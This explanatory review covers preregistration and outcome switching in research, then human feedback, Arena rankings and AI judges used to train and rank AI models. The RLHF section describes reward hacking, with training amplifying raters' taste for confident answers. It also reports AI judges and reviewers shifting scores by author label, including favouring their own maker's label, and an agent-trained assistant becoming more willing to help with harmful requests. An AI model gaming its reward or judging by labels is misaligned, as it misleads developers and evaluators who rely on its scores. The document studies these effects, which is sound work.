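Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% rate of positive results in the ordinary papers would be suspicious even without the comparison. If every hypothesis were true, and every study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, only 80% of the results would be positive. To reach 96% without selection, psychologists would have to be almost always right and almost never miss an effect. With the same 80% chance of detection, one would expect a rate of 44% if about half of the hypotheses were true.

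The two groups of papers may also have tested different kinds of hypotheses. Researchers may choose a registered report when they expect a negative result, because an ordinary journal would probably reject it. Many early registered reports were also replications. *Registered Reports*, by Nosek and Lakens, introduced a special issue of such replications. Replications often fail, but they probably can't account for the whole gap. If half of the registered reports were replications and half of those succeeded, while the rest still had positive results 96% of the time, the overall share of positive results would be 73%. The gap is therefore good evidence that ordinary papers leave out many negative results, though it isn't a precise measure of how many.

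### Registration with and without a plan

In economics, researchers can register a trial without committing to an analysis. The American Economic Association's registry asks for some basic information and makes a detailed plan optional. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, used the difference between registered trials with and without a plan to test whether the plan matters. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Researchers had preregistered 83 of the trials, 44 of them with a plan.

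Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of p-hacking in the results' z-statistics. A z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and one above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If researchers adjust their analyses until their results pass that threshold, too many results will fall just above 1.96 and too few just below it.

Preregistration alone made little difference. Among results near the significance threshold, the share that were significant was about 2 percentage points lower in preregistered trials than in other trials, which could easily be due to chance. But among preregistered trials, that share was about 10 points lower when there was a plan. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones for trials with a plan, compared with 2.09 times for trials registered without one.

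This evidence for plans is weaker than it first appears. Trials with a plan showed fewer signs of p-hacking than trials registered without one, but no fewer than trials that were not preregistered at all. If plans reduce p-hacking, trials with plans should do better than both groups. The researchers who registered without a plan may have been unusual, for example because they registered only to satisfy a journal. The difference between registered trials with and without plans also disappeared at the looser 10% threshold, and Brodeur and colleagues call that comparison exploratory because it was not in their own preregistered plan. They also counted a trial as preregistered if its researchers had registered it before it ended. Only 29 of the 83 were registered before they began.

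Comparisons in psychology have also given mixed results. Toth and colleagues (2021) found that 48% of results in preregistered studies were significant, compared with 66% in other studies. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 others and found that the preregistered ones did not have a smaller share of positive results. The findings may differ partly because Toth and colleagues counted only hypotheses stated in the introduction or the preregistration, which researchers have the most reason to want to confirm.

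Some plans are also too vague to restrict researchers. A researcher who registers "health outcomes" instead of the number of cardiac arrests can later pick almost any medical measure. About a third of the estimates that Brodeur and colleagues collected from preregistered trials used outcomes that the registration did not mention. In eight articles, this was true of every main result.

### Switched outcomes

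A plan also can't prevent p-hacking if nobody compares it with the published paper. In late 2015, a team at Oxford made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) found that 58 of the 67 trials had departed from their plans without declaring it, for example by leaving out planned outcomes or adding new ones. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added 365 undeclared outcomes, about five per trial. If a drug has no effect, testing five extra independent outcomes gives a 23% chance of at least one false positive.

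All five journals endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to declare such changes. The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The New England Journal of Medicine and the Journal of the American Medical Association rejected every letter, while the Lancet published most of those it received but took an average of five months. Some editors objected to the approach itself. One reply, quoted in *COMPare*, said that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", and that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones. That is true, but the team had counted any declared change as correct reporting.

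COMPare did not test whether the changes made the treatments look better, but an earlier review cited by Goldacre and colleagues gives some indication. Across the 27 studies in that review, the typical share of trials with a discrepancy in the primary outcome was 31%. Eight of the studies examined whether the changes favoured statistically significant results, and found that they did in half of the trials.

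Similar omissions occur in psychology. Franco and colleagues (2016) compared published experiments with the original questionnaires, which a research programme had made public. About 40% of the studies omitted at least one experimental condition, and about 70% omitted at least one outcome. The reported effects were about twice as large as the omitted ones.

Checking a trial's paper against its planned outcomes is slow, which may be why journals rarely do it. The Oxford team spent between one and seven hours on each trial. A journal could make this easier by requiring authors to submit a table listing every planned outcome and where it appears in the paper.

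### A retracted paper on rigorous research

In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published a paper in Nature Human Behaviour that seemed to show that reforms such as preregistration worked. Four laboratories spent six years testing new findings in social and behavioural science, using large samples, preregistration and open materials, and then repeated one another's studies. According to the Center for Open Science's announcement, *the reforms are working*, the effects of 16 findings were on average 97% as large in independent replications as in the original laboratory's test. In earlier replication projects, they had been about 50% as large. The Center promotes preregistration, and its director, Brian Nosek, co-wrote the paper.

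Protzko and colleagues wrote that "All confirmatory tests, replications and analyses were preregistered". Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, reported that this was untrue of the analyses behind Protzko and colleagues' main claim. The project's original aim was to test a "decline effect", the idea that merely studying a phenomenon could make it weaker. The laboratories found no such effect. Protzko and colleagues put most of those results in a supplement and focused their paper on how well the findings replicated, which nobody had planned to measure.

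In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes searching the project's online files for the missing plan. She found plans from 2018 and 2019, but neither described the main analysis. This mattered because there were several ways to define a successful replication. Protzko and colleagues counted any significant result in the expected direction as a success, and included laboratories' replications of their own findings. According to *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*, a news report in Science, the paper put the replication rate at 86%, compared with 30% to 70% in some other analyses. Without a plan for the main analysis, readers could not know whether the team had chosen this definition because it gave a high rate.

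The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction notice, quoted in Hullman's *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), cites a lack of preregistration for the main claim and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". Hill's *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* (2024) quotes the authors as saying they were "embarrassed by our elementary errors".

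The project had no comparison group of laboratories working in the ordinary way, so even a perfect preregistration would not have shown that rigorous methods caused the high replication rate. The retraction shows that reviewers can accept a claim of preregistration without opening the plan, even in a paper about rigour, but not that the methods fail. Without the public plans, however, critics could not have proved that the project had changed its aim. Hullman notes that a reviewer had raised problems years earlier with the paper's account of its pilot studies, so the journal and the authors had been warned about some of the gaps.

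### Severe tests and weak theories

The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that the purpose of preregistration is to let other scientists judge how severe a test was. A test is severe if it would probably support a correct prediction and contradict a wrong one. Someone who shoots at a barn door and then draws a target around the hole may be an excellent shot, but the target is no evidence of that, because any shot would have hit. Similarly, a researcher who picks the best of 20 outcomes may have found a real effect, but had a good chance of finding something even if there was none. On this view, preregistration can be useful even if preregistered studies are no more accurate on average, because readers can see which results came from a severe test.

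*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, by Szollosi and colleagues, argues that preregistration doesn't improve science much, because a statistical test is informative only if the statistical model closely matches the theory. Suppose a theory predicts only that stress harms memory. A researcher preregisters an experiment with one stressful task and one list of words, and finds no effect. Because of the plan, readers can be confident that the researcher didn't hide a better result. But supporters of the theory can still reply that the task wasn't stressful enough, because the theory doesn't specify how much stress harms memory.

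These positions are mostly compatible. Preregistration limits the error rate for the exact prediction tested, but it can't make that prediction a good test of the theory. They disagree mainly about whether writing a plan leads researchers to think harder about their theories. Szollosi and colleagues see little reason to expect this. In surveys, researchers say that preregistration makes them think more carefully about their hypotheses and designs, but this is their own impression, and their theories may not improve. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning research teams to preregister or not, then having outside experts rate the resulting designs without knowing which teams preregistered.

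Preregistration also leaves scientists' careers dependent on publishing striking results. Maziarz (2026) raises this objection in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, while accepting that preregistration makes p-hacking harder and reduces publication bias to some extent. Registered reports go further, because a researcher no longer needs a positive result to publish in a journal that offers them. But the incentive remains if hiring committees and funders reward striking findings.

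### Time and flexibility

Writing a good plan takes time, especially in economics, where a trial may have many outcomes and dozens of choices about how to handle the data. Brodeur and colleagues point out that finding this time is harder for researchers who have no assistants or little time for research, such as those early in their careers. A vague plan is quicker to write but loses most of the benefit. Registered reports also delay the study, because researchers can't start collecting data until reviewers have approved the plan. Some journals shorten the delay by letting authors book reviewers for an agreed date before finishing the plan.

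The other drawback is reduced flexibility. More participants may drop out than expected, a better statistical method may appear, or the researchers may learn something during the trial that changes which question is worth asking. If they had to follow the plan rigidly, they would then run a worse analysis. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, a defence of preregistration, accepts that planning takes practice and that researchers need judgement to report both what they planned and what happened.

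Researchers can plan for some surprises by writing conditional rules, such as which analysis they will use if more than a fifth of the participants drop out. For other surprises, they can report the planned and revised analyses side by side. If both give the same result, the change did no harm. If the results differ, readers can judge whether the reason for the change is good enough. Blind analysis gives researchers more freedom, because they can change the method as often as they like until they see the results. It works only if hiding the results doesn't hide the faults they need to find.

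## Human ratings used to train and rank AI models

Companies use people's ratings of AI models' answers, known as human feedback, both to train language models and to rank them. Physicists can hide a result until they have decided how to analyse it, but raters have to read the answers they judge, so blinding can hide only information outside the text, such as the model's name.

### How ratings become training

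Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes the training method in three steps:

1. The developer trains a language model that can follow users' requests.
2. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. A reward model is a second AI model that predicts which answers people will prefer.
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

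The reward model gives each answer a score, r. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, set out the usual formula for turning two scores into a prediction:

chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores predict an even split between responses A and B, and a 1-point lead for A predicts that 73% of raters will choose it. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

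The choices don't include the raters' reasons, so the reward model learns their biases too, and training can then exaggerate them. Suppose raters choose a confident answer over an equally correct hesitant one 60% of the time. The reward model will score the confident answer about 0.41 points higher. Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting too far from its starting point, and the best it can do under that penalty is:

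new odds of a confident answer = old odds × e^(score difference ÷ penalty weight)

If the model started out confident half the time and the penalty weight is 0.1, it will end up confident about 98% of the time. A biased orchestra jury picks the wrong player from a fixed group, whereas training changes the model to suit the bias. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model in training raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

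Human feedback is now only one part of training. According to Lambert, developers also train models on problems with answers that a computer can check, and use human preferences largely to shape style. This limits the harm from biased ratings in subjects such as mathematics, but not when a model gives advice or judges whether a request is harmful.

### What raters can't help seeing

A developer can hide the models' names and randomise which answer appears first. Randomising seems enough to deal with position, at least for people. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. The model in the first position won 49.9% of the time. Speed can also reveal something about a model, so a website could show both answers only when they are complete. The ranking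 in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* instead corrects for loading time statistically.

Length, formatting, confidence and flattery are harder to remove because they are part of the answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write more and less assertive answers. Raters noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji showed evaluators deliberately flawed answers, and the evaluators preferred those with factual errors to those that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

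For evidence on flattery, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite Sharma and colleagues' analysis of existing preference data, which found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest, but have not tested, that long exposure to distressing material could change what raters prefer. Checks on agreement would miss this problem if the same working conditions affected all the raters.

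Oprea and Bâra gave reward models some of these visible features directly, using a public set of human choices between AI answers collected by the AI company Anthropic. Reward models given only the text scored below 0.74 at predicting the choices, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal raised the best model's score to 0.84. Predicting raters' choices more accurately is an improvement only if the raters are right, because a reward model that has learned exactly how much they like long answers will also pass on that preference more faithfully.

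### Anonymous votes on Arena

The best-known public ranking of AI models is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor asks a question, reads the answers of two anonymous models, and votes before Arena reveals their names. Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the reward-model formula but gives each AI model a single strength score, β, for all its answers.

Blinding the votes left the influence of style untouched. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to remove that influence afterwards by adding style terms to the formula. With length alone, it becomes:

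ln(odds that A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ × z

z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) ÷ (length of A's answer + length of B's answer)

Here γ is the effect of length on the vote. Suppose A's answers usually have 600 words and B's have 200, so z is 400 ÷ 800, or 0.5. A wins 60% of their contests, so the left-hand side is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41. If γ is 1, length contributes 0.50, leaving −0.09 for the difference in strength. With answers of equal length, A's expected win rate would be only 48%, so B moves ahead of A in the ranking.

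The estimate of γ depends on each model's answers varying in length. If A always wrote 600 words and B always wrote 200, the votes alone could not show whether A won because its answers were better or because they were longer.

Arena's version also includes headers, bold text and lists, and rescales each difference by its standard deviation. When Li and colleagues applied it, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone.

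The size of the style effects varies between groups of voters. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, fitted the same terms to votes from two small arenas of their own. The table converts the coefficients into the change in an answer's odds of winning when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival:

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
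|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +28% | +18% | +48% |
| List items | +3% | +34% | +25% |
| Bold text | +2% | +25% | −1% |
| Headers | +2% | −1% | +12% |

The estimates from the two small arenas are imprecise. The first-round figure for length, for example, could be due to chance. Longer answers also tend to have more lists and bold text, so the formula can't reliably separate the effects of these features.

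### Whether style control finds the better model

Unlike blinding, style control adjusts for information the judges have already seen. A screen keeps an orchestra jury from seeing the player, but Arena's voters see the formatting. The formula then estimates how they would have voted if the two answers had looked alike. That estimate is fair only if style is irrelevant to quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may be better because it explains its reasoning. The formula would then treat some of the model's real advantage as bias.

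Style control can change a ranking substantially. In the French votes on Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Anyone who already thought GPT-5.3 was the better model would find the adjusted ranking more plausible, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this plausibility is not independent evidence for it.

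They therefore compared the rankings with tests that don't use votes. The raw ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do, across the 38 models in both. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.64. On all seven tests, the formatting-adjusted ranking matched slightly less well than the raw one, although each difference could be due to chance. Style control clearly changes what the ranking measures, but these comparisons give no sign that it makes the ranking a better measure of ability.

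A single value of γ is also a rough average. In conversations with one question, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 30% higher odds of winning, compared with 7% in longer conversations. Users decide whether to continue, so this difference doesn't prove that people care less about bold text as they read more.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. To find out which is fairer, researchers would need to show people the same content with different formatting, much as Brooks and colleagues used different voices for the same business pitch script.

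### Training on the votes

In RSI Arena, ten AI models working as agents each spent up to six days turning the same base model into an assistant. People then compared the assistants' answers without knowing which assistant had written each one, and the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Each agent then received the votes on its own assistant to use in training, and had three more days to improve it.

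The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved its ratings most, and its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (words or parts of words). Some of that extra length was probably useful, because 61 tokens is very short for many questions. With length and formatting controlled, eight of the ten assistants also moved closer to a reference model made by Nvidia, so longer answers did not explain all of the improvement. But the median gain on ability tests was only 2% of the gap between the base model and Nvidia's, and gains in votes were not correlated with gains on those tests. The agents' instructions had not mentioned safety, and one assistant became much more willing to help with harmful requests, with its score on a test of this rising from 2.6 to 24.5.

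### Llama 4 and the choice of what to submit

Anonymous voting also can't control which models a company enters. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score that put it in second place. The score belonged to an "experimental" chat version that gave long, chatty answers full of emojis, not the version people could download. When Arena tested the public version, it ranked around 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy, the leaderboard now includes only models generally available to the public.

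*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena had let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, just as a researcher who measures many outcomes can expect one to look impressive by chance. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best one is sensible, but it still needs to be tested again to check its score.

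The same study estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. Companies with more data can train their models on the kinds of questions that Arena's visitors ask. Arena disputed parts of the study. The study's proposed remedies, which include limiting private tests and forbidding companies to withdraw scores, are a form of precommitment because a company would have to commit to accepting a result before seeing it.

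A single score per model also leads developers who rely on it to underestimate how strongly people prefer one version of a model to another. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry scores predicted. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

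### Blinded experts in GDPval

Arena's visitors judge answers to their own questions, whereas OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations for GDPval, a test published in September 2025. These professionals supplied tasks based on their work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, along with a finished example of each. Other experts in the same occupation compared the example with AI models' attempts, without labels showing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the human's work in just under half of the comparisons, and later models have done better.

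Experts may still recognise the source after the labels are removed. A model may use a particular punctuation mark unusually often or lay out documents in a characteristic way, and sometimes it mentions its own name. An expert who recognises AI writing may rate it lower or higher for that reason. OpenAI could check whether experts recognise the source by asking them to guess it after each comparison, as researchers did with the redacted grant applications at the National Institutes of Health.

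Appearance also affected which model did well. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4.1 was especially strong on formatting and slide layout, while its own GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Layout is part of the job in a client presentation, so an expert who rewards it isn't necessarily biased. The expert would be biased if a neat layout made them overlook a wrong number, as assertive writing made raters overlook errors in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. A single overall preference doesn't show whether the expert valued the layout itself or missed an error because of it.

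### Criteria that change during grading

Arena lets voters decide what counts as a good answer. A company testing its own product usually wants to set the criteria first, but people often revise them once they start reading answers.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people who build products with language models use a tool for checking AI outputs. The AI's task was to pick out up to three well-known people, places or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Participants chose criteria, some of which the tool suggested, and graded outputs as good or bad. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake and reinterpreted existing ones, and Shankar and colleagues call both changes criteria drift. Two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how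 common this was, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

Drift in a grader's standards can make equally good models look different. Suppose two models each produce outputs of which 30% include one entity that isn't a proper noun. A grader checks 50 outputs from model A and then 50 from model B, failing such outputs among the first 40 but passing them after that. Model A fails 12 times, or 24% of the time, and model B never fails. Mixing the outputs in random order would remove most of the unfairness to A, but the grader would still judge some outputs more strictly than others. Only regrading the first 40 by the later standard would fix that.

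Refusing to change also has a downside. One participant gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, despite no longer thinking it was bad.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2024) separated the criteria people wrote before seeing any AI answers from those they wrote afterwards. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had used such services. Each read three prompts in their field, such as a request for advice about a breakfast cereal, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI answers to each prompt and revised or added criteria.

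The experts' first criteria drew on their training. One dietitian, for example, wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. None of the dietitians' first criteria were about whether the answer was easy to understand, but after reading the answers, they wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about that.

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether the changes people make to their criteria after seeing outputs are real improvements or reactions to those particular outputs. There is evidence for both. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them, which looks like learning, because the answer revealed a danger the first criteria had missed. But the same dietitian also asked for a bulleted list of foods, and participants in general tended to turn features they had just seen and liked into requirements. A criterion that requires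 a bulleted list will needlessly penalise a model that presents the same advice well in a paragraph.

The experts, the other participants and several AI models all wrote criteria, which became more alike after they read the answers. They may all have discovered what matters, or they may simply have reacted to the same features, since they had all read the same three answers. A better test would be to give two groups of experts answers from different models. If the two groups' revised criteria became more alike, that would suggest learning, whereas if each group's criteria moved towards the answers it had read, that would suggest a reaction to those answers.

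### Piloting, freezing and regrading

The two explanations call for different precautions. If people learn from outputs, they should see some before they settle the criteria. If they merely react to them, they should write the criteria first. An organisation can do both:

1. Experts write criteria from the task alone and keep a dated copy.
2. They grade a pilot sample from several unnamed models and revise the criteria.
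3. They freeze the criteria and use them to grade new outputs in random order.
4. If they find a serious omission, they change the criteria, regrade every output, and report the results under both versions.

The dated copy of the criteria shows which ones were added later. The pilot sample should include outputs from several models, so that the criteria don't reflect the tendencies of just one model, and none of these outputs should appear in the final test.

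Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, since a new model can make new kinds of mistake. They compare this with courts that keep refining a legal standard as cases arrive. An organisation can still compare two models fairly if it applies the same version of the criteria to both. When it revises the criteria for a later model, it can regrade a sample of old outputs under the new version to see how much of any change in scores comes from the revision.

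The studies are good evidence that criteria change, but neither tested whether the revised criteria led to better judgements. Both were small, and Shankar's participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Clear criteria don't help if a rater has no settled opinion to apply. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded request for nearly the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

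Less consistent raters also judged prompts to be less harmful, by about 13 points on average. This difference matters more than random inconsistency, which averaging many ratings reduces. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They describe the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but if the filter removed the less consistent half of the raters, the overall average would rise by only about half that much.

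The flipped verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but they don't show that the remaining raters were right. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Filtering out inconsistent raters could then remove people who use the middle of the scale thoughtfully. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether filtering produces better reward models.

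Ratings can also be consistent without being valid. A rater may always pick the longer answer, or always take "helpful" to mean "informative" while a colleague takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Repeating questions won't reveal that difference in interpretation, and the remedy is clearer guidelines.

In Ghafouri and colleagues' study, demographic, ideological and psychological traits barely predicted which raters would be inconsistent, so a company can't easily screen for inconsistency when hiring. It could instead repeat one question in twenty, which adds only about 5% to the work, and examine unstable answers before deciding whether the fault lies with the rater or the question.

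### The cost of better ratings

Experts are the most expensive remedy. Comparing two pieces of work for GDPval took an expert more than an hour on average. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons would take more than 10,000 hours of skilled work, compared with about 167 hours for short chat answers that take a minute per comparison. A developer can save money by using experts only where ordinary raters are likely to miss mistakes. But experts can't replace users entirely. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, users thought about layout and plain language from the start, while the dietitians mostly did so after reading the answers.

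Longer guidelines also take more time, and raters may not manage to apply them all. Three of Shankar and colleagues' nine participants found it hard to keep every criterion in mind and wanted to grade one at a time. Grading this way resembles a structured interview, but scoring eight criteria at 30 seconds each takes four minutes, while a single overall choice is quick. Some criteria don't need a person. Software can count an answer's words more accurately than a rater can, so raters can judge what software can't check.

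Detailed guidelines also transfer decisions from the raters to the people who write the guidelines. If a company defines "helpful" as "informative", its raters will agree with each other more often, but the model will learn the company's definition, even if many users wanted emotional support. In HealthBench, a test of medical answers, OpenAI made this transfer explicit by having physicians write the criteria and an AI model apply them.

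## Hiding names, labels and order from AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of human raters. It reads only what the software puts in its prompt, so hiding who wrote a text means leaving out the author's name and any filename, affiliation or disclosure statement. These other details can easily be included with the text by accident, and any of them can change the score.

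### The same text under different filenames

Popov (2026) tested whether the author named in a filename changes an AI judge's rating. *Same Text, Different Filename* used four texts that Popov had written and never put online: an exam answer, an overview of junior chess in Wales, a teaching assignment and a book excerpt. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rated the quality of the writing from 0 to 10 under six filenames. One filename was neutral, and the others attributed the document to Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each judge rated every combination of text and filename 152 times, always in a new conversation, for a total of 10,944 ratings.

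Changing the label typically moved the score by 0.1 to 0.2 points, averaged over the four texts. For a single text, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring labels reached 0.39 points for Sol, 0.68 for Argon and 0.85 for Sonnet. The texts Sonnet scored highest and lowest were 1.9 points apart, so changing the filename could move its score almost half as much as changing the text.

The direction of the effect also depended on the text:

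| Text | Argon: "Chen" minus "Sergey" | Sonnet: "Claude" minus the average of "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" |
|---|---|---|
| Exam answer | +0.24 | +0.75 |
| Chess overview | +0.01 | −0.49 |
| Teaching assignment | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Book excerpt | −0.35 | −0.56 |
| Average | −0.05 | −0.10 |

A label's effect on any one text has two parts:

effect = the label's average effect + an extra effect on this text

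The extra effects cancel out across the texts, so you can't tell their size from the average. On average, Argon looks almost fair to authors called Chen, but an author who loses a third of a point on a book excerpt isn't helped by another Chen's bonus on an exam answer. The French juries' opposite biases on different instruments could cancel out in the same way.

Subtracting a label's average effect from every score would leave the rest of the label's effect in place, whereas hiding the label removes all of it. Popov estimated how much this matters in a second study, with 90 AI-written texts and 25,920 ratings. The average effects made up 64% of the variation that labels caused in Sol's scores and 63% in Argon's, but only 18% in Sonnet's.

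The numbers depend on the set-up. The filename was a line in the prompt because the service connecting to the models cut off the names of uploaded files. In a small check with the exam answer, Sonnet added 0.69 points for the "Claude" label when the filename was in the prompt, but deducted 0.28 when it opened the files through a different tool.

### Labels in AI peer review

A filename is irrelevant to the quality of the writing, but some labels may carry information about it. From 2027, every paper submitted to the ICLR conference must state how its authors used AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) changed only this statement in 150 of these submissions. Six AI reviewers then rated the versions from 0 to 10, producing 23,652 reviews.

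Ratings did not change significantly when a statement disclosed AI help with writing, code or research instead of saying that the authors had used no AI. Three of the six reviewers gave lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors checked each step. Asked for a rating without a written review, Argon deducted 0.48 points and Sonnet 0.19. All six reviewers deducted between 0.22 and 4.12 points when the statement said AI had done everything.

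Small deductions can still get a paper rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers rated highest by a single AI reviewer. They then added the statement about the agent to one accepted paper at a time. With the reviewers that penalised the statement, the rejection rate for these papers was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than when they were reviewed again without it.

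For Jev, a reviewer model that gives a probability for each possible rating, the damage depended on how the conference used those probabilities. Suppose Jev gives a paper a 60% chance of deserving an 8 and a 40% chance of deserving a 6. The most likely rating is 8 and the average is 7.2. If the statement shifts the chances to 51% and 49%, the most likely rating is still 8, but the average falls to 7.02, which may be just below the cut-off. In the simulation, the statement raised the rejection rate among accepted papers by 13 percentage points when the conference used the most likely rating, and by 77 points when it used the average.

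The reviewers deducted points without checking the code or the data, and authors who expect that will understate what the AI did. A reader might reasonably trust experiments less if an AI agent ran them, and the study can't show whether the deductions were too large because it did not measure the papers' true quality. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences consider requiring authors to disclose what the AI did but not passing that statement to an AI reviewer, which would remove the penalty.

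Authors' institutions have also affected AI reviewers, though not in every study. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) had nine older models review 252 ICLR papers with invented authors at higher-ranked or lower-ranked universities. All nine favoured the higher-ranked universities, but this often didn't show in the final ratings. When one small model, Ministral 8B, reviewed papers that ICLR had accepted, the higher-ranked university got the better final rating in 4.3% of comparisons and the worse one in 1.5%, with ties in the rest. When ratings were averaged using the model's probabilities, the figures were 68.6% and 26.6%. These larger percentages count even tiny differences, so they show how often the model favoured each university, not by how much.

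*When AI reviews science* (2026) found a larger effect from one added sentence. Telling the AI reviewer that a paper came from a "world-leading lab" raised its score by 0.25 points on average, and telling it that the paper came from a "lesser-known institution" lowered the score by 0.72. In contrast, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (2026) found no effect of authors' prestige in two models. One of them gave average scores of 7.43 with no author, 7.44 with a prestigious one and 7.38 with an obscure one. The models in the two studies may respond differently to prestige, and a sentence in the instructions may draw more attention to it than an author line does. The near-equal averages could also combine gains for some papers with losses for others, as Argon's did, so they don't rule out an effect on individual papers.

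### Human and AI readers with the same labels

People react to such labels too, so an AI judge might still be the fairer choice. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested both people and AI models, using 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote a rival version of each passage, and 556 people and 13 AI models chose the version that better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped ones.

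| Labels | People choosing the AI's version | AI models choosing the AI's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Effect of the labels (swapped minus correct) | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

Human and AI judges both favoured whichever text they thought a person had written, and the effect was about two and a half times as large for the AI models. It persisted when Haverals and Martin used the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" instead of labels that named Queneau.

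One of the exercises bans the letter e, and GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. The AI judges chose it in 29% of runs when they knew an AI had written it and in 64% when they thought a person had. Human judges chose it less often when they thought a person had written it (18%) than when they knew an AI had (39%), although only about 30 of them saw each label.

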